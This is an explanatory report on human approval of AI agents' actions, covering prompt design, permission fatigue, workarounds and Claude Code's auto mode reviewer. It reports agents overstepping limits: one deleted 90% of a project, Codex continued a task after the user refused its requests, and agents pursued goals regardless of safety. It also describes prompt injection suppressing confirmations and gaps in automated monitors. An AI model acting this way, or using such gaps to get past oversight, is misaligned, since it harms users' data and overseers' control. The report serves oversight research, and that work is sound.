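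Most of the gain came from giving people more facts. The ledger contained the same facts as the log but organised them. After adjustment, people's approval rate for unsafe requests was 7.9 percentage points lower with the ledger than with the log, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The ledger may therefore be no safer than a plain log, though people decided about five seconds faster with it. It also didn't help when a violation depended on a chain of several steps, where both groups approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests.

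These volunteers spent about half a minute on each decision, and half the requests they saw were unsafe. A programmer at work has much less reason to read so carefully. If people refused only one benign request in 200 and kept the same *d′*, they would catch about 9% of unsafe requests with the short description and 21% with the ledger. That is a real improvement, but even with the ledger about four in five unsafe actions would still get through, and habituation would probably lower *d′*.

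The ledger also depends on its monitor. In a separate test with 120 violations, the monitor flagged 107, missed seven and marked six as having too little evidence to judge. A clear but wrong statement of the consequence might make a user less careful than no statement. Hossain and colleagues raise this danger and propose testing people with deliberately wrong summaries.

The choices a prompt offers matter as well as the description. In many products, clicking "always allow" for a file-search tool lets it search every folder it can reach. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents ConLeash, a system that offers narrower choices, such as allowing searches only in the project's sales folder. If the agent later tries to search the user's home folder, ConLeash prompts the user again.

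In a test of ConLeash, 16 people chose "always allow" in 46.3% of decisions, compared with 13.3% when the prompt offered only a blanket "always allow". The saved answers covered 41.9% of the agent's later tool calls, so people had fewer prompts to answer, and the remaining prompts were about something new. Fifteen of the 16 preferred ConLeash. However, only three had said beforehand that they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "always allow" just to make prompts go away. Such users could just as easily click the widest option on a longer list.

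### When the prompt appears

Many browser and desktop agents finish a whole task and then let the user check the result. For *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) watched eight people use agents this way. When the result was wrong, people usually reviewed the agent's steps from the beginning to find the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid every later step.

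Zhou and colleagues turned this pattern into a model that schedules checks to save time. Each check takes a few seconds, but the longer the agent runs unchecked, the more likely it is to have made a mistake, and the more steps the user may have to search and the agent may have to redo. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, all *n* steps in a stretch succeed with probability *pⁿ*. For an image-editing task, they assumed 12 steps and a 91% success rate per step, which gives a 32% chance of completing the task without a mistake. The model starts at the last step, where the user always checks, and works backwards to find the earlier checkpoints that minimise the expected total time.

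In a trial with 48 people, tasks took an average of 229 seconds with the scheduled checks and 265 seconds with a single check at the end, a saving of 13.5%. The saving was about 29% when the agent made its mistake early and 2% when the mistake came in the middle, but tasks took 4.5% longer with the scheduled checks when it came late. People also spent 38% less time on each check, since they had only the latest steps to review, and 39 of the 48 preferred the scheduled checks.

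The trial measured time and preference, and the agent could fix every mistake in it by redoing the work. An agent cannot restore a deleted backup or recall a payment, so a schedule that minimises time could place the check after the damage. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's accuracy. The trial also included a mistake in six of each person's seven tasks. With a more reliable agent, the model would schedule fewer checks, and people would have less reason to take each one seriously.

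An agent can ask for approval of its plan before it has done anything. Anthropic found that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single permission requests. People may think harder when asked this early, but the figures can't separate the effect of timing from other differences between plans and commands. A plan gives users more to disagree with, is written in ordinary language, and appears far less often. Rejecting it also wastes little work, whereas refusing the fortieth command may leave a nearly finished task incomplete.

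Approving a plan also doesn't determine what the agent will do. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for its later actions. The user in the invoice example could have approved a sensible plan, because the agent went wrong only when it read the vendor's note.

### Rules written in advance

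People might decide more carefully if they set general rules before the agent starts, when no task is waiting. Yan tested this with the same simulated day of email and travel, in which the agent overreached in seven of its 18 actions.

Two other groups did not judge every action. In one, a model let eight routine actions through and passed the other ten to the person. People in the other group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

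| Design | People | Prompts per person | Overreach approved when prompted | Overreach blocked overall | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person judges every action | 34 | 18.0 | 40.3% | 59.6% | 142 s |
| Model filters first | 44 | 10.0 | 46.1% | 53.9% | 120 s |
| Person writes rules | 35 | 10.9 | 66.8% | 39.6% | 129 s |

The rule writers blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the people who judged every action, with a 95% interval from 8.1 to 32.1. Their 14.5-point gap with the model-filtered group was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Writing rules cut the number of prompts but didn't reliably save time once setup was included.

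The rules did little because people rarely used them to decide anything. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". The clearest missed opportunity was the rule on reading private information. Every such action that day was overreach, so "never" would not have blocked any legitimate request, but 23 of the 35 people chose "ask". When prompted, 17 of those 23 let the agent read their private messages and 15 let it read their bank transactions. However, they didn't know when they wrote the rule that no legitimate request would come.

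When prompted, the rule writers approved each of the seven overreaching actions more often than either other group did. Selection explains some of this, because people who chose "never" no longer saw the prompts they would probably have refused. But it can't explain all of it, because even if we count everything the "never" rules blocked as a refusal, the rule writers let through 60% of the overreach, compared with 40% for the people who judged every action. Yan recruited some rule writers after the random assignment had ended, but the gap was larger, at 25 points, among the people assigned at random.

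Yan's data can't show why this happened. People who have written a rule may feel they have already dealt with the risk, and then treat the prompt as a formality. The participants who wrote rules reported feeling as much in control as the other groups, so a developer who relied on user ratings wouldn't have noticed the problem. The study also used a simulated day and imaginary money.

Yan suggests showing users which future actions an "ask" rule would send back to them for approval. The system could also turn repeated approvals into a narrow rule, such as allowing messages to a recipient whom the user has approved several times. This resembles ConLeash's approach. Both let people make a rule about a concrete case, which is easier than deciding in advance about every possible deletion.

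### How much effort a yes demands

A prompt can make approval slower or harder than refusal. In a 2013 experiment, Cristian Bravo-Lillo and colleagues found that most people miss a change in a familiar dialog. They also tested ways to make the change harder to miss. Some designs only highlighted the important text. Others delayed the risky option or made people do something with the text first, such as type it out. People who saw these obstructive designs were two to three times as likely to make an informed decision as people who saw an ordinary dialog.

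In a follow-up the next year, repetition reduced people's attention to the ordinary dialog and to some of the improved ones, but not to the two designs that forced them to interact with the text that changed. Typing the text makes people look at it, while a delay only gives them time to read, which they can spend waiting for the button.

This is a good argument for making users type a detail of the action to confirm it, as some software already does. GitHub, for instance, asks owners to type a repository's name before they delete it. Typing "yes" would soon become automatic, but the name is different for each repository. An agent could likewise make the user type the name of the folder it wants to delete or the amount it wants to pay. However, this directs attention to one detail, and the danger may be in another. In the invoice example, a user could carefully type "report.csv" without learning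 what the file contained.

A prompt can also make people think before they see the machine's answer. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested such "cognitive forcing" designs with 199 people who made decisions with an AI's advice. One design had people decide for themselves before they saw the advice. The designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but people gave the worst ratings to the ones that worked best. A developer who chooses a prompt by user satisfaction would therefore tend to reject the most protective one.

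Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues at Google (2015) redesigned Chrome's SSL warning, which most people had been clicking through, to help people understand the threat and to get more of them to turn back. In a field experiment, the share who turned back rose by nearly 30 percentage points, but the redesign failed to improve understanding. The researchers attributed the increase to "opinionated design", which made the safe choice a prominent button and put the way past the warning behind a less obvious link.

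Designers could copy this by making "deny" the prominent button in an agent's prompt, but only where denying is usually right. If a coding agent did this for every command, users would mostly learn to find the "allow" button. The design suits actions that a separate check has already flagged as suspicious.

Hospitals have tried making risky drug orders almost impossible to place. In computerised ordering systems, a soft alert is a warning the doctor can dismiss, while a hard stop blocks the order or requires someone else to override it. Brian Strom and colleagues (2010) tested a nearly hard stop in a randomised trial with 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals. The alert appeared when a clinician ordered the blood thinner warfarin together with a particular antibiotic, a combination that can cause serious bleeding. Clinicians dropped the order after 57.2% of alerts in the hard-stop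 group, compared with 13.5% in the control group.

The researchers nevertheless ended the trial early, because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients, two waiting for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The alert didn't distinguish the dangerous orders from the few in which a patient needed both drugs or needed one of them soon. If the trial had measured only how often clinicians heeded the alert, it would have looked like a clear success.

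Hard stops have done better elsewhere. Emily Powers and colleagues (2018) reviewed 32 studies of them. Among studies that measured patients' health, 79% found an improvement, and hard stops did better than soft ones in three of the four studies that compared the two. Eleven studies reported unintended effects, including delayed care and staff avoiding the blocked procedure. Hospitals may be less likely to publish a hard stop that failed, so the review probably overstates the success rate. The systems that staff liked had usually been designed with heavy staff involvement and revised several times.

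The hospital evidence supports hard stops for actions that are nearly always wrong and can wait while someone checks whether this case is an exception. Deleting a company's backups fits that description, but installing a software package doesn't, since programmers do it constantly and for good reasons.

Designers can also require the user to be present. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a "Watch Mode" that switched on when the agent used its visual browser on sensitive sites such as email or bank accounts. The agent paused whenever the user became inactive or left the conversation. By contrast, Yan proposes a short countdown for reversible actions, after which the agent goes ahead unless the user cancels. The countdown saves users a click, but if nobody is watching, their only protection is the ability to undo the action later.

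### Who decides that a prompt is needed

A fixed rule in the harness reliably triggers a prompt for every action of a certain type, but many of those prompts are needless. A second model can pick out the actions that deserve one. Google's *Computer use*, the documentation for a tool that lets a model operate a screen, describes an internal safety system that can mark an action as allowed, blocked or in need of the user's confirmation. Claude Code's auto mode goes further and rarely prompts the user. Anthropic explains that after a block, the agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the user directly, and that routine approval prompts return only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

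Yan's results give little sign that people take approval prompts more seriously when they are fewer and better chosen. Seven of the ten prompts in the model-filtered group concerned overreach, compared with seven of 18 for people who judged everything, yet the filtered group still approved 46% of the overreach. This may be because the prompts used the same neutral description in both designs, so people weren't told that a model had flagged these actions as questionable. Browser malware warnings include the reason they appeared. Approval prompts might work better if they also included the model's reason for flagging an action, though people might then trust the model's mistakes.

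The agent can also decide when to request confirmation. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to do this before actions that affect the outside world, such as sending an email or completing a purchase. In tests for the 2025 system card, it requested confirmation before 91.0% of relevant actions, which OpenAI considers an underestimate because of flaws in the test. Two versions of its predecessor, Operator, scored 90.8% and 92.1%. ChatGPT agent's rate was higher for the most serious actions, at 100% for financial transactions and changes to sharing permissions, and 99.9% for high-stakes messages.

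If an agent asks before 91% of the actions it shouldn't take, and the user refuses 60% of those requests, as Yan's participants did when they judged every action, together they would stop about 54% of those actions. With the 13.6% refusal rate from Anthropic's trial, they would stop about 12%. In both cases, most of the actions that get through are ones the user approved, so training the agent to ask more reliably would add little.

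These rates also measure only how often the agent asks when it should, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100%. They come from tests in which the agent was presumably trying to serve the user, but a prompt injection that turns the agent against its user could also stop it from asking. The same system card reports that ChatGPT agent resisted 67% of a deliberately hard set of attacks that tried to make it fetch private data and send it out. When the agent decides whether to ask, the user is relying on trained behavior that the harness doesn't enforce.

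Developers also have reasons to train agents to ask less. In the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI lists "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" among the deceptive behaviours it tests for. OpenAI says its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, fills in routine gaps from context and asks when the answer could change the outcome. This is good behaviour, provided the model can recognise which gaps are routine. Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2026) found in *Just Do It!?* that agents operating a computer consistently tended to pursue their goal regardless of whether it was safe, feasible or sensible in context. An agent with that tendency may not notice when it should ask.

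Newer models seem to have better judgement about their own actions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in realistic browsing and office settings, Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to make unauthorised transactions, lose data or get around controls. Fewer bad actions mean less harm, but people are worse at catching bad actions when they are rare.

### Does overseeing an agent wear people down?

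Mitchell and colleagues argue that no single prompt can solve the problem, because using agents erodes the abilities people need to oversee them. They summarise this as "oversight degrades the overseer". It extends an argument the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made about industrial automation in 1983. The more a machine does by itself, the less practice its operators get and the less they know about what is going on, so they are least prepared when they have to step in.

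They argue that a programmer who delegates coding gets less practice and slowly loses the knowledge needed to spot a bad change. Meanwhile, the agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, so the programmer falls back on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. They also argue that approving one routine step after another encourages quick, automatic thinking, and that people find it hard to switch to careful analysis when a dangerous step appears.

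When training agents, developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could reward agents for confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which would make users even less careful. This could happen without any developer intending it, whenever approval doesn't match correct behaviour.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. Research on automation supports the claim that people lose attention and practice, and the habituation experiments fit it well. Mitchell and colleagues' evidence that language models directly affect thinking comes partly from users' own reports and from an early study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a model's help. This does not show that those people would approve more dangerous commands. The training loop is a hypothesis, and Mitchell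 and colleagues call it a potential one. They note that developers are shifting from human feedback to feedback from other models, and take this as a reason not to count on human ratings to correct the problem. But the shift would also weaken the loop, since approvals from tired users would have less influence on training.

Proposed remedies include several kinds of "strategic friction". A user could record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or choose whether to see the recommendation at all. At high-stakes moments, the prompt could include a question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" Other remedies reduce the number of decisions the user has to make. The agent could finish a logical unit of work before presenting it for review, and automated checks could handle anything that needs no judgement.

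The remaining measures are for employers. They could schedule breaks, rotate reviewers between tasks, and have people regularly do the work without an agent to keep their skills. They could also stop rewarding output alone and assign reviews to someone who doesn't benefit from approval. A separate reviewer has less reason to approve things without checking, but may not know what the user wanted, and someone who uses an agent alone has no colleague to do the review.

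Mitchell and colleagues argue that people's adaptation to search engines doesn't show they will adapt to agents, because a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions and requires the person to follow a plan as it unfolds. They also doubt that better explanations will solve the problem, since tired users won't read them and fluent explanations can increase misplaced trust. The ledger study partly supports those who favor better explanations, since people given more evidence made better decisions, but these people weren't tired and made only 12 decisions.

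Of these remedies, planted tests may have the most direct experimental support. An employer would occasionally insert a known bad action into the prompts, block it from running, and see whether the reviewer catches it. Anthropic's trial used this method to measure attention, and the method resembles the bursts of practice that helped people find rare targets in Jeremy Wolfe's baggage-screening experiments. Planted tests would also show an employer when someone has stopped reading. But Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and managers could use the results to judge performance. Reviewers who know the score counts may also learn to recognise the planted actions and still approve real bad ones.

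## How do people get around friction?

Many people who use coding agents every day turn off the approval prompts, and then the quality of the prompts' design no longer matters. A workaround is anything a user does to get the result without the friction, such as paying an engineer to install OpenClaw. Some workarounds, including many in hospitals, leave a control switched on but defeat its purpose.

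### Rules that silence the prompts

Anthropic reported that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written an allow rule for shell commands, and that the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Some rules allowed any shell command. Many more allowed any command that starts an interpreter such as Python or Node, which runs whatever code the agent passes to it.

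Anthropic gives figures of 5% and 43% for these two kinds of broad rule, but its wording could mean percentages of all active users or only of those who wrote rules. In the first case, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a broad one. In the second, just under half did.

One broad rule can prevent almost every later prompt, because the harness checks saved rules before prompting the user. Suppose a user is tired of approving test scripts and allows every command that begins with "python". The harness checks only how the command begins, not what the program does, so it will also allow a Python program that erases the home folder or sends the user's passwords to a stranger. This matters even when the agent isn't under attack. The ordinary delete command would still trigger a prompt, but a line of Python that deletes the same file would not.

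A user who writes a rule to approve certain commands automatically never sees the warning dialog that comes with bypass mode. Prompts for other commands keep appearing, so the user may believe that they still approve everything important.

Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. That figure probably overstates the problem, since it counts users who accepted even a single narrow rule. The share of interactive sessions that started in bypass mode, 25%, is a better guide, although some of those sessions may have run in the isolated environments where Anthropic recommends using it.

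Claude Code's auto mode now ignores allow rules that are broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code. It doesn't delete them, so they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode.

### Damage after automatic approval

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Automatic approval, which removes the prompts, contributed to 80 of them. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and involve 13 products. In 158, someone suffered actual harm, and the rest describe attacks that researchers demonstrated or flaws that could lead to harm. In one case, a user of the coding agent Cursor turned off delete protection so the agent could clear out duplicate files, and it later deleted 90% of the project. Among reports that showed whether the user could recover, 40% involved permanent loss of at least some data.

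Sandboxes sometimes block legitimate work, such as running a project's tests, and many harnesses then offer to rerun the failed command outside the sandbox. According to the study, repeated prompts of this kind push people to disable the sandbox entirely.

The 80 reports are 28% of the total, close to the 25% of Claude Code sessions that start in bypass mode. This similarity doesn't show that bypass mode is as safe as answering prompts, because the reports come from many products and include flaws that hurt nobody. People may also be reluctant to publicise an accident they caused by switching off their own protection.

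### Fatigue, deadlines and trust

Programmers often say they approve an agent's requests so that they can keep working. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners who used agents and a survey of 115 more, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster. Another, with three hours to deliver some code, said they would read nothing, test the result and ship it if it worked. A third had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring once the requests began to look alike.

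In the survey, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 20.6% said they approved requests by default. But 47.7% said they read requests carefully, and 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions. These answers are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's trial, in which testers missed most of the dangerous commands. The respondents were volunteers describing their own behaviour, and people probably overestimate how carefully they read.

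Salerno and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't treat repeated approval as evidence of a lasting preference. This is a problem for systems that learn permissions from past clicks, including Yan's proposal to turn repeated approvals into narrow rules. If someone approved ten messages to a colleague because they were in a hurry, a rule based on those approvals would apply their hurried decisions to future messages.

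Some approvals do reflect trust. About 32% of respondents said they watched an agent less closely once it had performed reliably, and 57% were more willing to grant permission to a tool or vendor they trusted. A click made out of trust looks the same as any other, so a developer would need to ask users whether they want a rule, preferably when no task is waiting.

Refusing can also seem pointless. One interviewee turned down several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking but carried on with the task. The interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach complied with their refusals. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users rule out a whole approach as well as a single action. For example, a user could forbid anything that requires their password, not just opening the file that contains it.

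### When ignoring security advice makes sense

A user can understand a risk and still decide that a precaution isn't worth the trouble, though security staff often blame workarounds on laziness or ignorance. For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees at two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. Their decisions depended most on what they personally stood to gain or lose by complying. People put up with a certain amount of effort for security, and Beautement and colleagues found that compliance declined beyond that point.

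If people have such a budget, an agent's prompts draw on the same one as password rules, security training and their employer's other demands. A prompt about a harmless command uses up patience that the user may need for a dangerous one. Seventeen interviews can't show how large the budget is or how quickly it recovers. But *Comply or die is dead*, a later analysis of interviews with 126 employees, also found that people broke security rules mainly because the rules got in the way of their work.

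Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argues that users are often right to reject security advice. Suppose an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim spends 10 hours clearing up. The average loss is six minutes per user per year, or about one second a day. A precaution that takes each user longer than a second a day therefore takes more time than it saves, even if it works perfectly.

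Herley applied the same reasoning to phishing. He put annual US losses at $60 million, or 33 cents for each of 180 million adults online. At the minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, that pays for less than three minutes of each person's time. If each of those adults spent a minute a day checking web addresses, and their time was worth twice the minimum wage, the cost would be $15.9 billion a year, more than 200 times the losses.

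In general, a precaution is worthwhile only if

*C* < Δ*p* × *H*

where *C* is its cost, *H* is the harm from an attack, and Δ*p* is how much the precaution reduces the chance of suffering that harm.

The same test applies to an agent's prompts. In the study of the consent ledger, people took about 16 seconds to judge a short prompt. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, and reading carefully raises the chance of catching it by 50 percentage points. A user would have to spend almost nine hours reading 2,000 prompts to prevent one dangerous action. If a typical mistake takes an afternoon to repair, a programmer saves time by clicking without reading.

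This argument is weaker when the harm can be catastrophic. Many people would spend nine hours to avoid losing the only copies of their family photographs, and an average can hide such losses. Herley's estimate of phishing losses also reflects the precautions some people already take. If everyone stopped taking them, phishing would be more profitable and the losses would probably grow.

People also have less reason to put up with friction when someone else bears the loss. Herley points out that banks refunded most phishing victims, so customers gained little by being careful. Similarly, a programmer spends their own time answering an agent's prompts, while their employer or its customers may suffer most if the agent leaks data. Skipping the prompts can therefore be reasonable for the programmer even when it is bad for everyone else.

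### Barcodes on doorjambs

Hospital staff also work around safety checks, even though a mistake could kill a patient. In many hospitals, nurses must scan the barcodes on a medicine's package and on the patient's wristband before giving a dose. The system compares both with the prescription and raises an alert if either doesn't match.

In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (2008), Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues studied barcode checks on medication at five US hospitals through observation, interviews and computer records. They identified 15 kinds of workaround. Nurses stuck copies of patients' barcodes on doorjambs, supply cupboards and scanners, or wore them on their sleeves, to avoid scanning the patients' wristbands. Some scanned one package several times when a dose required several tablets, assuming that the other packages were identical. Others silenced the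 alarms to avoid disturbing patients.

Nurses can also override the system openly and record a reason. At four of the hospitals, they did this for 10.3% of the medicines they gave in one month, or 31,772 doses. For 24,620 of these the recorded reason was a scanning failure with no further details, and for 5,062 the medicine had no readable barcode. Some barcodes were unreadable because someone had covered them with a label reminding staff to scan. When nurses overrode the check on the patient's identity, the most common reason was a missing or damaged wristband.

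Nurses blamed only 35 of the medicine overrides on scanning being slower or harder than other methods. The true number may be higher, since it is safer to tell an employer that a barcode wouldn't scan than that scanning took too long. Even so, Koppel and colleagues found 31 probable causes of workarounds, including flat batteries, lost wireless connections and carts too large for patients' rooms. Many of these could stop even a nurse who wanted to follow the procedure. Agents' sandboxes cause a similar problem when they block a legitimate build or test, even for a user who wants to comply.

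Scanning a copy of a patient's wristband can do more damage than openly overriding the scan. An override leaves a record that nobody completed the check, while scanning a copy records a successful check, possibly for the wrong patient. Approving an agent's command without reading it has the same effect as scanning a copy, because the log will show that a person authorised the command.

Newer research suggests the problem persists. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a review of qualitative studies, found that barcodes improve accuracy and consistency, but that these benefits are easily lost when the technology doesn't fit clinical work.

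### Passwords on sticky notes

Hospital computers log users out quickly so that nobody else can use a doctor's account while the doctor is away. Koppel, Smith and colleagues, in *Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations*, describe how staff get around this. At one hospital, they put styrofoam cups over the sensors that detected when someone had left the computer. At another, the most junior member of the team had to keep pressing the space bar on everyone's keyboard. Whole units shared passwords taped to medical devices, and one software vendor gave out stickers for users to write their username and password on.

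These rules take up a lot of clinicians' time. One doctor's dictation system logged him out after five minutes, and logging back in took a minute. He estimated that he spent almost an hour and a half of a 14-hour day logging in. But staying logged in is dangerous, because doctors have ordered medicines for the wrong patient on a computer that a colleague had left logged in.

Sharing logins appears to be common. In a Hebrew-language survey of 299 medical staff and students by Hassidim, Korach and colleagues (*Prevalence of Sharing Access Credentials in Electronic Medical Records*), 220 (73.6%) said a colleague had given them a login. All 45 residents said so, compared with 38 of 66 nurses. The true rate is uncertain because about 2,500 people probably saw the invitation, and those who had shared logins may have been more interested in answering.

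When asked for their reasons, about 83% of interns said they had needed the system for their work but had no account, compared with 10% of nurses. Interns and students move between departments often, and getting an account can take longer than the placement lasts, so they had duties they couldn't carry out within the hospital's rules.

Hassidim and colleagues propose an emergency option that gives a junior staff member full access for one action and notifies a senior colleague or security officer. Similarly, an agent could let a user in a hurry authorise one blocked action without creating a permanent rule, and the harness would record the action for later review. This would help only with exceptional actions, since a programmer who needed it every few minutes would soon look for a way to turn the control off.

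### Scammers who coach the user

An attacker can also get around friction by talking the user through it, as in ClickFix scams. A website claims that a page, document or video call isn't working and tells the visitor to fix it by pasting and running a command. The scam appeared on Windows in early 2024, and the security company Huntress published a detailed account of Mac versions in December 2025, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* (2026). The security company ESET recorded growth in ClickFix of more than 500% in the first half of 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Apple counters ClickFix attacks with macOS Terminal warning*. These attackers chose a method that didn't trigger the existing warnings, as criminals did when they moved to other file types after Microsoft blocked macros.

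Some of the scams exploit people's trust in AI. Objective-See describes one that researchers at Moonlock Lab found in February 2026. When people searched Google for help with their Mac, a sponsored result at the top of the page led to AI-generated instructions hosted publicly on Anthropic's platform. The instructions included an encoded command, so even someone who read it carefully would have seen only a meaningless string of characters. More than 15,000 people had viewed the instructions.

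Apple responded with a warning in macOS 26.4, released in March 2026. When someone pastes a suspicious command into Terminal, the Mac's command-line program, the computer blocks it and explains that scammers often give such instructions. MacRumors' *Apple Details Terminal Anti-Scam Warning in macOS* (2026) notes that the warning mentions instructions from websites, chat agents and phone calls. Chrome and Firefox already had a similar defence against an older version of the trick. They make people type "allow pasting" before they first paste code into the developer console.

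Apple's Terminal paste warning appears only if the user doesn't regularly use Terminal and copied the command from somewhere like a website or messaging app, according to Apple's *If your Mac blocks a Terminal command paste or script*. Early versions seem to have interrupted regular users too, and 9to5Mac suggests that Apple may have changed this. Programmers who paste commands all day therefore have little reason to look for a way to turn the warning off, and beginners still see it when they are most likely to need it.

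The user can still choose "Paste Anyway", and a scammer can tell them to. Apple offers no such button when the computer recognises the command as known malware, but that barrier doesn't work against malware Apple hasn't identified. A delay like Google's one-day wait for unverified Android apps may protect someone being coached by a scammer better than another button.

Agent developers should expect the same tactic. An attacker could use a fake troubleshooting page to get people to start their agent in bypass mode or paste a broad allow rule into its settings. Targeted warnings like Apple's would suit these changes because most people rarely make them.

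### Can friction leave people less safe?

A looser default may prevent more harm than a strict one that people abandon, as the pension results suggested, and a rough calculation with invented numbers illustrates when. Suppose that serious damage occurs in 6 of every 10,000 sessions when an agent prompts for every action, in 20 when it runs in bypass mode, and in 8 under a looser default, in which the agent works inside a sandbox and prompts only when it needs to leave.

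If everyone kept the default they were given, the strict one would be safer. But if a quarter of its sessions moved to bypass mode, the average would be 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 20 = 9.5, which is worse than the milder default. In general, the strict default becomes the more dangerous choice when the share of sessions that move to bypass mode exceeds

(*m* − *s*) / (*b* − *s*)

where *s*, *m* and *b* are the rates of damage under the strict default, the milder default and bypass mode. Here the threshold is 2/14, or one session in seven. The calculation assumes that nobody abandons the milder default and that the people who switch would otherwise face the same risk as everyone else.

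Friction is less likely to be worse than no protection. A user who turns off the prompts is roughly as safe as if the prompts had never existed. Friction leaves them worse off only if it does further damage, such as leading them to disable a sandbox they would otherwise have kept or to rely on a check that isn't working. Koppel and colleagues found that some nurses stopped reading medicine labels because they trusted the scanner to catch mistakes. Research on habituation suggests that friction can also make people less attentive to other warnings.

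To find out whether the harm from workarounds outweighs the benefit of a safety check, researchers have to measure the harm as well as count the workarounds. *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration* (van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues, 2017) describes a study designed to record both workarounds and medication errors in four Dutch hospitals. Even a strong association would be hard to interpret, because an understaffed ward is likely to have more of both. An association also wouldn't show whether patients would be safer without the scanners, since a check that staff sometimes evade may still catch many errors.

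Anthropic compared harm in Claude Code sessions that used manual approval with harm in sessions that used auto mode. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and used a model to grade how serious any damage was and whether the user had asked for it. Serious unrequested harm, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged manual approval sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions. However, users had chosen their own modes, and the systems may have flagged the two kinds of session for different reasons. The comparison also leaves out people who had abandoned manual approval for bypass mode, although any damage they suffered should count against the default that drove them away.

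A randomised trial of defaults would be a better test, provided it also counted damage to people who later changed their settings. Anthropic's switch to auto mode as the default offers a weaker but quicker check. If prompts had been driving people to bypass mode, the share of sessions that start in bypass mode should have fallen after the switch. Anthropic says Gusto, a payroll software company, adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers to bypass the checks entirely. One customer's experience can't show how common this is.

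## Can automated checks and sandboxes replace the approval prompt?

Automated reviewers, sandboxes and undo systems can together replace most approval prompts. Each fails in different situations, and none is reliable enough to replace the prompt for every irreversible action.

### How auto mode decides

When the agent proposes an action in Claude Code's auto mode, the harness runs a fixed series of checks and stops at the first one that determines the outcome. Anthropic's *Permission modes* lists the checks in order.

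Auto mode checks saved rules first. Users can write allow rules, deny rules, and ask rules, which bring up a prompt. Auto mode ignores the broadest allow rules, so the commands they cover go on to the later checks. Narrow allow rules, such as permission to run a project's tests, still apply.

Next, the harness allows read-only actions and edits to files in the project folder, except for some protected files. Anthropic reasons that programmers can inspect these edits afterwards through version control, software that keeps earlier versions of a project.

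The remaining actions, mostly shell commands, network requests and changes outside the project, go to the automated reviewer, which Anthropic built in two stages. First, a model told to block when in doubt gives a quick yes or no. If it flags an action, a second stage reasons about the action at length and often allows it.

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the content the agent has read. The agent therefore can't argue for a bad action, and instructions hidden in a web page can't reach the reviewer directly. But the reviewer also can't check facts against that content. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks a job number, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. A separate check scans incoming content for prompt injection and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

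If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason. Repeated blocks bring back approval prompts, and auto mode resumes once the user approves an action. In an unattended run, nobody can answer a prompt, so the blocked action doesn't run and the agent continues with its other work.

Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep going without asking clarifying questions. This reduces interruptions, but Zhang and colleagues found that agents that consulted the user overstepped less often. If consulting the user was the reason, auto mode leaves more overstepping for its own reviewer to catch.

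### Making the user spell it out

A clear request from the user overrides most blocks. Anthropic gives the example of a force-push, which can overwrite the shared history of a project's code. "Clean up the repo" doesn't authorise one, but "force-push this branch" does. That permission normally covers one action, so the user has to give it again next time. The user has to name the specific thing at risk, just as GitHub makes them type a repository's name before deleting it.

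No request can override a hard denial. The built-in one covers data exfiltration, which means sending code, passwords or other sensitive material to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this has to run the command personally or leave auto mode. One key press switches the session to Manual mode, where an approval prompt appears as usual. The user has to make this switch, because auto mode also blocks the agent from sending keystrokes to its own interface.

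Anthropic has kept this deliberate friction for a small group of actions. It will probably last for the same reason as Microsoft's macro block: few people run into it often. Companies can add their own hard denials, and a deny rule that an administrator sets centrally is a barrier. The built-in denial is not a barrier for a programmer working alone, who can remove it by replacing the list in the settings file.

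### How often the reviewer gets it wrong

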